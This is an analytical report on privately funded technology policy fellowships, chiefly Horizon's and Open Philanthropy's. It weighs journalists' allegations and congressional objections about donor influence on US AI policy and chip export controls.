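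The policy also has other good explanations. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should no longer just keep a relative advantage over its rivals in important technologies but seek "as large of a lead as possible", as CSET reported at the time. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, so a tougher policy had support in both parties. Matheny had already left the White House to run RAND, which later had a part in the 2023 executive order on AI. Chhabra had worked at Brookings as well as CSET, so his knowledge can't all be credited to CSET.

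CSET stayed in contact with the officials afterwards. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, spoke at its offices in December 2022 at an event that included Kevin Wolf, a CSET senior fellow, according to CSET's *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez*. Less than a week later, Rasser and Wolf (2022) praised the controls' scope and timing in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. The event and the article show access and agreement, but they came too late to explain the decision.

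CSET most likely supplied people and technical knowledge to an administration that already wanted to be tougher on China. That could have made the controls earlier or more precise, and the difference may have been large. It is much less likely that the administration would have imposed no controls without CSET.

The case is also only indirect evidence for fellowships. CSET had more than $100 million in funding and years to build research on the subject, and its former staff entered government as officials with authority. A first-time fellow with a one-year placement has none of these advantages, although one who stays might gain them later.

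It is also unclear whether the controls served the donor's purpose. Open Philanthropy listed arms races between states as one of the dangers when it funded CSET. A large American lead might give developers time to be careful, but trying to get one might also make China race harder.

### What survived the change of government

The CSET alumni who still held senior White House posts left when President Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025. Political appointees normally leave with the president who appointed them, so influence that depends on their posts can end abruptly.

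President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on his first day and extended the freeze until October. Although there were exceptions, including for national security, the freeze closed the usual route from a temporary placement to a permanent job in many agencies. Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes the mass layoffs that followed as part of an unprecedented threat to the civil service. Agencies first dismissed many of their probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have few protections, so a fellow who had just accepted a permanent post would have been among the easiest people to dismiss.

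Horizon's 90% retention figure can't show how much damage this did. It counts alumni who moved into a full-time role after the fellowship, so it would apparently still include someone who joined an agency in 2024 and lost the job in 2025.

Some of the policies stayed in force after the people who had worked on them left government. The Trump administration kept the basic chip controls of October 2022, although in December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. But a much broader rule on chip exports, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, lasted only until May 2025. By then the older controls had been in force for more than two years, and companies and allied governments had adjusted to them.

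The US AI Safety Institute also survived, under a new name. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. A draft bill described in Axios' *AI+ Government* would expand the center's role by requiring the developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to it. The institute is an example of how policy can last, but nobody has shown that fellows were responsible for its creation or survival.

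A placement programme can protect itself against a change of power by having people in both parties, but it has to recruit them separately. Of the 12,938 senior and policy aides in Montgomery and Nyhan's data, fewer than 50 worked for members of both parties, so a fellow who starts with a Democrat is unlikely to move to a Republican's office.

Horizon was fairly well prepared. By the Washington Examiner's count, it had placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, and the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, had also recruited from the programme. Its alumni now include people at the State Department and at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Horizon has clearly kept its access, but these placements don't show whether its Republican hosts have become more concerned about catastrophic risk.

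In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in the executive branch. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred people who had held a security clearance. It attributed the demand for fellows to the security risks of the newest AI models. The administration had cut the civil service heavily the year before but still needed people who understood the technology.

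Horizon has also begun expanding into the states, where a federal hiring freeze doesn't apply and a new president doesn't replace the people in charge. State legislators usually have far fewer staff than members of Congress, so one fellow adds proportionally more to an office's capacity. But staff may influence legislators differently there. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, members who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike, and by some measures they voted less alike.

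## What have journalists alleged, and do the allegations hold up?

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico presented Horizon's fellows as part of a network through which Open Philanthropy was pushing Washington to focus on AI catastrophe. Two years later the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, linked the fellows to effective altruists' support for limits on chip exports. Both reports were largely right about who funded the fellows and what they worked on, but neither showed that a fellow had changed a law to suit the funder. The most damaging evidence concerns how the programme chose its first fellows, and neither article included the strongest piece of it.

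### Was the funder hidden?

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, David Skaggs, the former congressman who called for full disclosure, said that paying congressional fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group, using a supposedly independent foundation to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought the influence was largely hidden. He worried that Open Philanthropy could steer Congress without legislators knowing about the conflicts of interest.

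The early record suggests that Open Philanthropy did not try to conceal its involvement. It put its own name on the first fellowship and told applicants why it cared about the subject. It also published a grant page with the cost of the first cohort and a list of the fellows and their host organisations.

As the programme grew, outsiders could learn less about its funding. After Horizon took over, the fellowship's title no longer included the funder's name, and much of the later money came through donor-advised funds. Levine declined to give Politico a total for spending on the fellows, explaining that it would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year. The foundation's costs therefore still depended on individual renewals after the programme had moved to Horizon, which is somewhat at odds with Levine's emphasis on the separation between the two organisations.

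Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about the foundation's current share, but a month later he openly discussed its launch grants with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Skaggs's suspicion of deliberate masking is unproven, but he had good reason to ask for fuller disclosure.

### Work on laws that mattered to the funder

Nobody seriously disputes that fellows worked on subjects in which Open Philanthropy had a strong interest. In September 2023 senators held a closed meeting on AI with the heads of large technology companies. Photographs from inside the room show at least two Horizon fellows, who worked for Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich.

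Bordelon also quoted Open Philanthropy's call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which lists "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's duties. This is good evidence of what the funder expected, but not that a particular fellow wrote a particular bill.

Tim Stretton, the watchdog who wants fellows kept from working on their funders' policy interests, described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff in Congress. That was an exaggeration, because Open Philanthropy was a foundation that wanted to reduce the risks of AI, although its main funder had invested in an AI company.

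The host offices that replied said they made their own decisions. Any office would say that, but some also gave more useful details. The House Science Committee told Politico that its fellow was helping to advance the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip manufacturing and research, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Senator Todd Young's biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI and was mainly supporting his work on a national commission on biotechnology. Rounds's office did not reply.

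These accounts suggest that hosts often used fellows for work the hosts already had to do. Stretton's facts are still right, because the fellows' subjects overlapped with the funder's. That would be a conflict of interest if a wish to change policy counts as an interest, but the ethics rules leave this unclear.

### Present harms and speculative ones

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the senators' September meeting. She feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought the danger was greater because Congress pays attention to technology only briefly. If legislators would act on AI only once, a law aimed at hypothetical future systems could use up the chance to regulate existing ones.

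Most of Politico's evidence for this concerned people other than the fellows. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony at a September hearing had confirmed his fear that AI was a very dangerous development. One witness was Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, which had received Open Philanthropy money. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Levine said Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe. Some fellows worked on present harms, including the one who studied how to audit AI tools for equity.

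Groups with other priorities could still reach Congress. That same month, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance had far less money and coordination than Open Philanthropy's network. She may well have been right, but nobody appears to have found a bill on bias or privacy that lost time or support because staff were busy working on catastrophic risk. Showing that the fellows diverted Congress would require such an example.

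Legislators are clearly able to consider children's use of chatbots and the risks of advanced models in the same year, so the idea that Congress would have only one chance now looks wrong. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two proposals that were before legislators in June 2026: a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for the most advanced AI models, and the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots check their users' ages. State legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills since January, though many of these will fail.

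### Licensing, OpenAI and Anthropic

Raji also objected that few companies could meet the requirements of the licensing plan that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed for advanced AI, so the plan would protect companies already ahead, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By October 2023 Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive,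 Dario Amodei.

Levine answered that regulating the most advanced models would impose costs mainly on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and would therefore help smaller developers who didn't need a licence. Politico reported that many experts disagreed. Both sides can be right, depending on who needs a licence. Suppose one costs $10 million. That adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $50 million model, so if both need a licence, the rule favours the larger company. If only the billion-dollar model needs one, the smaller developer pays nothing until it tries to catch up with the leaders. Levine's argument therefore holds for companies that intend to stay small, while Raji's applies to those that want to compete at the top.

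The evidence about motive is weaker. Levine pointed out that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz has promised to give away any returns from Anthropic, so he does not stand to get richer from it, though he would have more to give away if the company did well.

The two companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it in June 2023 because he thought it looked like "picking winners". A fellow who promoted licences to help Anthropic would have been promoting a policy that one of its founders opposed. Open Philanthropy had also explained its worries about AI when it funded CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Concern about catastrophe explains the fellowships better than profit does.

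People close to Open Philanthropy did lobby for licensing. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder had set up. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the proposal wasn't final. The email is evidence of private advocacy, but Alstott was not a Horizon fellow.

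The closest link to the fellowship is Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about such moves in general, Zwetsloot said that working for a large AI company doesn't make someone a supporter of it, and that some former employees are quite critical. That is true, but it doesn't show what this fellow thought or did about licences.

### Did the programme select for belief?

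Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Bordelon then quoted a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects. The foundation added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to have any particular worldview. By October 2023 the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

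The 2022 document and the denial can just about both be true, because an interest in catastrophic risks may mean only an interest in the subject. A virologist can want to work on pandemic policy without believing that a pandemic, or AI, is likely to end civilisation. Most specialised fellowships look for people who care about their field.

An earlier announcement is much harder to reconcile with the denial. The fellowship's organisers advertised the first round in 2021 in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Apart from the right level of seniority, the first criterion they listed was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", followed by suitability for policy work and some relevant expertise. They also wrote that the fellowship aimed to enlarge the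 community of people working at the intersection of US policy and the foundation's longtermist work.

The application form asked people to explain how their interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. For the second round, in 2022, the organisers dropped the word "longtermist" from their announcement but still wanted applicants to be sufficiently aligned with the foundation's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks, which means more than being curious about those subjects.

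Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum would have known that shared priorities counted as well as expertise, but someone who read only Open Philanthropy's official application page could reasonably have thought that expertise was enough.

Levine's defence also makes the announcement more important, because if Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, Zwetsloot and the other consultants must have applied the criterion. Nobody has published their scoring sheets, so we don't know how much weight they gave it. The announcement emphasised communication and teamwork, and the organisers may have treated alignment as a minimum requirement that most serious applicants met. But they did say they would consider it, so the denial isn't credible as a description of the first cohort.

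It may be accurate for later ones. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon in 2025 asked applicants short questions about their motivations and experience, and used methods such as blind grading to assess them fairly. Blind grading hides names, which can reduce bias based on sex or ethnicity, but graders still see what an applicant writes about AI risk. But a question about motivation is normal in any application for public service, and the criteria published in recent years don't include agreement with a donor.

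Where a programme advertises can affect the mix of beliefs in its cohort more than how it screens applicants. If a fifth of qualified applicants share the funder's worries and selectors are twice as likely to choose them as anyone else, a third of the cohort will share those worries. If selectors ignore beliefs, but three-fifths of the applicants are worried because they heard about the fellowship through forums where such views are common, then on average three-fifths of the cohort will be worried.

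Horizon has continued to reach such audiences. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* is a post seeking Horizon applicants on LessWrong, a forum with many members who fear AI catastrophe. The fellowship has also appeared on university careers pages, so the forums are only part of its recruitment. Horizon could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing its scoring criteria and the share of applicants and fellows who came through each channel.

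### The attack from the right

By late 2025 the political direction of the criticism had changed. The people Bordelon quoted in 2023 mostly worried that Congress would neglect civil rights and write rules that protected leading AI companies. The Washington Examiner's criticism concerned export controls on AI chips, and its main congressional examples were Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee.

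Both stories centred on Moskovitz's money and effective altruism, but they made different accusations. In 2023 critics suspected the fellows of serving AI companies. By 2025 the suspicion was that they served a movement whose preferred policy would reduce sales at Nvidia, one of the industry's most important suppliers. The Examiner nevertheless repeated Stretton's old remark about the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia's view of the chip rules obviously reflects its revenue strategy. An industry plan to place staff in Congress would probably not start with a policy that Nvidia has reason to oppose.

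The Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks also support export controls. That weakens its case, because a Republican office that wants to be tough on China has reason to support restricting chips without an effective altruist suggesting it. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows also disagree with one another about the controls.

The article also reported that Jason Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and that Horizon's senior director for programmes had, like Zwetsloot, worked under him at CSET. These links show that a fairly small group of people built several of the main institutions in this field, but they aren't evidence that anyone told a fellow what to recommend.

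Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts decide what fellows work on. It has placed fellows with both parties, which is consistent with that reply but doesn't resolve the concern about the funder, since a donor who wanted lasting influence would want fellows in both parties. Donor-advised funds make Horizon's claim about its donors hard to check.

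### Do other programmes do the same?

When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also pay for congressional technology fellows. The practice is common, but these two programmes were not entirely separate from Horizon, which gave money to both in 2023.

The table compares several such arrangements. They differ mainly in whether the funders had a commercial interest in the policy and in how much the public could find out.

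| Programme | Who paid | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS's AI fellows, 2023 | Five technology companies (about 35%), plus foundations, nonprofits and individuals | The companies' names and combined share |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's technology fellows, 2023 | Google and Facebook as named sponsors | The company attached to each fellow |
| TechCongress, 2023 | Foundations, after an initial gift from a technology investor | Major funders, fellows and host offices |
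| Federation of American Scientists' Day One fellows, 2021–22 | Schmidt Futures and other donors | Most fellows' names, but not how much Schmidt Futures gave |

Two months after his first investigation, Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. The fellows worked for five senators and the Banking Committee. Two of those senators, Heinrich and Rounds, also had a Horizon fellow each.

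The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023 he told the head of AAAS that Congress could not wait until the next year's class of fellows for help with AI. He then asked friends at the companies for money, and AAAS had the fellows in place by October. Mundie says he acted on his own initiative. AAAS says the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where the fellows went.

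AAAS's much larger fellowship programme got most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. The five companies gave it nothing that year except for the AI fellows. Horizon says it accepts no corporate money itself, but its gift to AAAS that year helped to launch the AI fellowships, which companies also funded.

Stretton objected to the AAAS fellows too, comparing them to Banking Committee staff paid by large banks. This suggests that he wasn't singling out effective altruists. His comparison is stronger here than in Horizon's case, because these companies sold products that the Senate was considering regulating. Because the companies' share was only 35%, the fellows probably fell outside the Senate's restriction on people paid mainly by one company or industry. No office told Bordelon that it would give up its fellow, and the spokesperson for the Banking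 Committee's chairman defended the practice.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was more open about its sponsors. It had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook, working in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson. Both companies said they had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. Naming the sponsors made the possible conflict of interest easy to spot but did not remove it.

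TechCongress is the comparison that reflects best on fellowships in general and, in some ways, worst on Horizon. Its founder, Travis Moore, once had to advise on a complicated cybersecurity bill as a congressional aide. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him deeply uncomfortable. TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on funders such as the Knight and Ford foundations.

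Moore also told Bordelon that he saw wanting to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency as a warning sign in applicants. TechCongress looks for a general interest in technology, which makes it harder for a donor to use the programme to promote one cause. Horizon was designed around a few technologies that its first funder considered especially important. That focus gives hosts more specialised help, but it also means Horizon can't fully answer its critics by pointing to TechCongress.

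Moore's defence of fellows does apply to Horizon. He argues that staff who understand technology are better able to resist lobbyists. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Horizon spent $5.2 million in total in 2024. An office that turned down every outside fellow would still hear from these companies, and might have no one who could tell when their claims were wrong.

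Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that fellows usually leave after a year or two, so Congress keeps losing their expertise. Better funding rules wouldn't solve this problem. According to Moore, two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay, but just under a third were able to.

**Eric Schmidt and the White House.** Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In March 2022 Politico had reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy he and his wife financed, had indirectly paid people at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Winters (2022) discussed the payments alongside Schmidt's investments, which included Abacus.AI and Rebellion Defense, a company developing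 AI for the military.

Schmidt Futures was legally a company, so it could not sponsor staff directly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It gave money to the Day One Project at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that could. *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 24 Day One fellows across the government. Schmidt Futures replied that it was only one of 20 contributors. Its legal form also exempted it from reporting its grants to the tax authorities, so outsiders could not check how important its contribution was. Good Ventures, by contrast, has to list its grants.

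Some of the watchdog's evidence is weaker than it first appears. It noted that a fellow who also worked at Schmidt Futures disappeared from the federation's website around the time of Politico's report. But another fellow with no known connection to Schmidt disappeared a few months later, so the first removal may have been routine. Schmidt's investments were also so broad that almost any technology post could have seemed relevant to one of them. One of the fellows Tech Transparency Project linked to Schmidt also appears in Open Philanthropy's list of its first cohort, which shows how hard it can be to tie a fellow to a single donor.

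The evidence from inside the White House is stronger. The science office's lawyers urged one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures was funding, and the office's general counsel later filed a whistleblower complaint about the possible conflicts of interest. Another official, Marc Aidinoff, spent six weeks on a Day One fellowship before becoming the office's acting chief of staff. The deputy chief of staff for workforce wrote in an August 2021 White House email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. Officials therefore saw Schmidt Futures as the funder, even though the fellowship formally belonged to the federation.

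In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked the science office to list everyone working there under the Act, identify those whom the federation paid, and hand over their agreements and its communications with Schmidt's organisations within two weeks (Grassley 2023). COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reported in its newsletter article *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* that he sent similar letters to nine other federal bodies. Democrats still controlled the Senate, and COSSA doubted the inquiry would get far.

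## What have Congress and the Trump administration objected to?

Senator Grassley wanted to know who was paying people in the White House science office. Members of Congress who later complained about AI policy were mostly concerned with other issues, such as research grants and foreign influence. The main exception was Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who asked four agencies in July 2024 about AI staff paid from outside the government. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, but there is no public evidence that any fellow lost a post as a result.

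### RAND and the executive order on AI

RAND drew much of the early criticism because in 2023 it both took money from Open Philanthropy and helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that year to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET. He used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy classed both gifts under the risks of advanced AI, though some press reports describe the combined sum as money for AI and biosecurity. Matheny also had discretion over a separate $14 million gift from Open Philanthropy, which he put towards biosecurity, including work to bring more people into that field.

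RAND received more than those three gifts. Good Ventures' tax return lists $26.7 million for RAND in the year to June 2023, and the three gifts can account for at most $19.5 million of that. The support also continued. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million for purposes that include the training programme and a new centre for China studies.

The executive order Biden signed on 30 October 2023 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to develop standards for AI safety. It also required companies building very capable general-purpose models to report on their training and safety tests, and companies with very large computing clusters to report those clusters.

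Cruz described RAND's part in the order in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), relying mainly on a Politico report from December 2023. Days before the order was signed, Matheny had said openly that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing.

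The written drafts are stronger evidence of RAND's influence than the matching recommendations, since officials and outside experts were often discussing the same ideas. RAND therefore seems to have influenced the order, probably more than any Horizon fellow has been shown to have influenced a policy.

It's harder to say how much of this was due to Open Philanthropy. RAND says its funders have no control over its findings, and Open Philanthropy left the spending decisions to Matheny. But a funder that picks a leader it already agrees with rarely needs to give instructions, and Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. The money probably helped people at RAND do more of what they already wanted, much as Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists help legislators.

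### A bipartisan letter about research grants

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the AI Safety Institute, which NIST was setting up under the executive order. The signatories were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

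One complaint was about how NIST planned to award research money. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The members asked for a briefing and told NIST to award the money openly.

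The lawmakers were also unhappy with the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential", that researchers had not revised them in response to expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reports that they wanted NIST to avoid paying for invalid evaluation methods or for research that companies kept secret. They thought good tests for large language models could take years to develop, and they didn't want NIST to rush.

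The members did not mention effective altruism or fellowships. They mentioned RAND only in a footnote, citing its report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico about the connection to a planned RAND award and said that people on the committee were worried about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy. Their account may be true, but a technology company could have its own reasons to dislike a think tank that helped write rules for AI developers. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups.

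Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thought the letter showed that Congress was noticing ideology "wrapped up in scientific language". The members' own words support a narrower reading. They wanted open competition and better evidence, and could have asked for both regardless of who funded the researchers.

NIST's spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not decided anything. It isn't publicly clear whether RAND ever received an award.

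The House Science Committee had taken a Horizon fellow and had defended the fellow's work to Politico two months before the letter. Nobody has reported whether the fellow had any part in the letter. If the placement was meant to make the committee friendlier to donor-funded AI safety research, it evidently failed.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported outrage among NIST employees who expected Paul Christiano to join the AI Safety Institute. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and some had threatened to resign, according to at least two anonymous sources. The choice reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

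Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment in April. Her department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, emphasised his technical record. Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had run the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models with human intentions. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also launched a project to test the most advanced models independently of the companies that made them. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work the executive order required on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

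The unrest is hard to verify, because the people who described it were anonymous and no resignation over the appointment appears to have become public. The case is also weak evidence about privately paid fellows, because Christiano took a government post and a cabinet secretary was responsible for choosing him. The employees' reported worry was about his beliefs, and an institute that tests AI for catastrophic dangers will attract people who think such dangers are real. That belief could still bias their judgement, but publishing their methods and letting outsiders check the results, as the House members had asked, would be a better protection than excluding everyone who is worried.

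### Ted Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation about outside salaries (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). The White House had announced in April that agencies had completed everything the executive order required of them within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz wanted to know who had done the work.

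He suspected that agencies had borrowed fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and that these fellows were shaping policy to suit their funders. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he cited Politico's investigation of Horizon. He also cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

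The number of new hires doesn't support much of this. Agencies could have given the work to existing staff, as Cruz acknowledged. Even by January 2026, Horizon had placed only a little over 80 fellows, many of them in Congress and think tanks, so they can't have done much of the work on an order with more than 100 tasks. Cruz also concluded that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside, although Moskovitz's money came through a foundation.

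Cruz's request for information was better justified than his argument. He asked the Commerce Department for the title, office and duties of everyone working there under the 1970 Act or similar schemes, with a copy of each agreement. Agencies did not have to report these assignments to OPM, so Congress had no easy way to count them. The department was asking for money for 39 more AI posts at the time, so it was reasonable to ask how many people it already had.

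Cruz set a deadline of 15 July, but no answers from the agencies appear to be public. He was then in the minority and could not force them to reply. He has chaired the committee since January 2025, but no findings about the fellows appear to have been published since.

In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the Washington Examiner later used freedom of information requests to show how Matheny, while he worked in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 Act. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government repaid it every month, so taxpayers covered the cost, contrary to what Cruz had suspected.

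The arrangement still shows how useful a donor-funded institution can be to its former leader. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Matheny recruited from CSET when he needed someone to work on AI policy. Semafor has called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's attempt to restrict chip exports, which strengthens the case that CSET's people influenced that policy. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

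In his September letter to Matheny at RAND, Cruz pointed out that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, that Horizon placed staff at RAND, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, a position the Washington Examiner has described as advisory. He was less careful elsewhere in the letter, wrongly calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and spending several pages accusing RAND of helping the administration censor social media.

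His best point was about Matheny's other roles. In September 2023 Anthropic had named Matheny one of five members of the trust that oversees the company, so the head of a think tank that was helping to write reporting rules for AI developers also helped oversee one of those developers. The two roles conflicted, even if Matheny had nothing to gain financially.

Cruz also asked RAND to identify everyone working there who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. A full answer should have included any Horizon fellows and would have shown how much of RAND's AI staff depended on outside salaries.

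On 21 November 2024, according to FedScoop, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether GovAI, a British research institute, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or person to register with the Justice Department.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes the letter at length. GovAI was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute. It had commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and Cruz wrote that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. A NIST document on the misuse of advanced models cited GovAI's work several times. Cruz described GovAI's American branch as a shell with a "virtual office".

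Cruz had good evidence that GovAI was foreign and tried to influence American policy. The law also requires an agent to act for someone else, and his case for that was weaker. His letter mentions research collaborations between GovAI and the British institute, but these don't show that the British government was giving GovAI orders. He could argue instead that the American branch was acting for its British parent, and he did call GovAI the "principal", meaning the party that an agent serves. But he then concluded that GovAI itself should register. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

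The quoted parts of the letter do not mention fellowships. But GovAI now runs fellowships in Washington, and Cruz's reasoning could apply to them if the fellows also lobbied for particular policies on GovAI's behalf.

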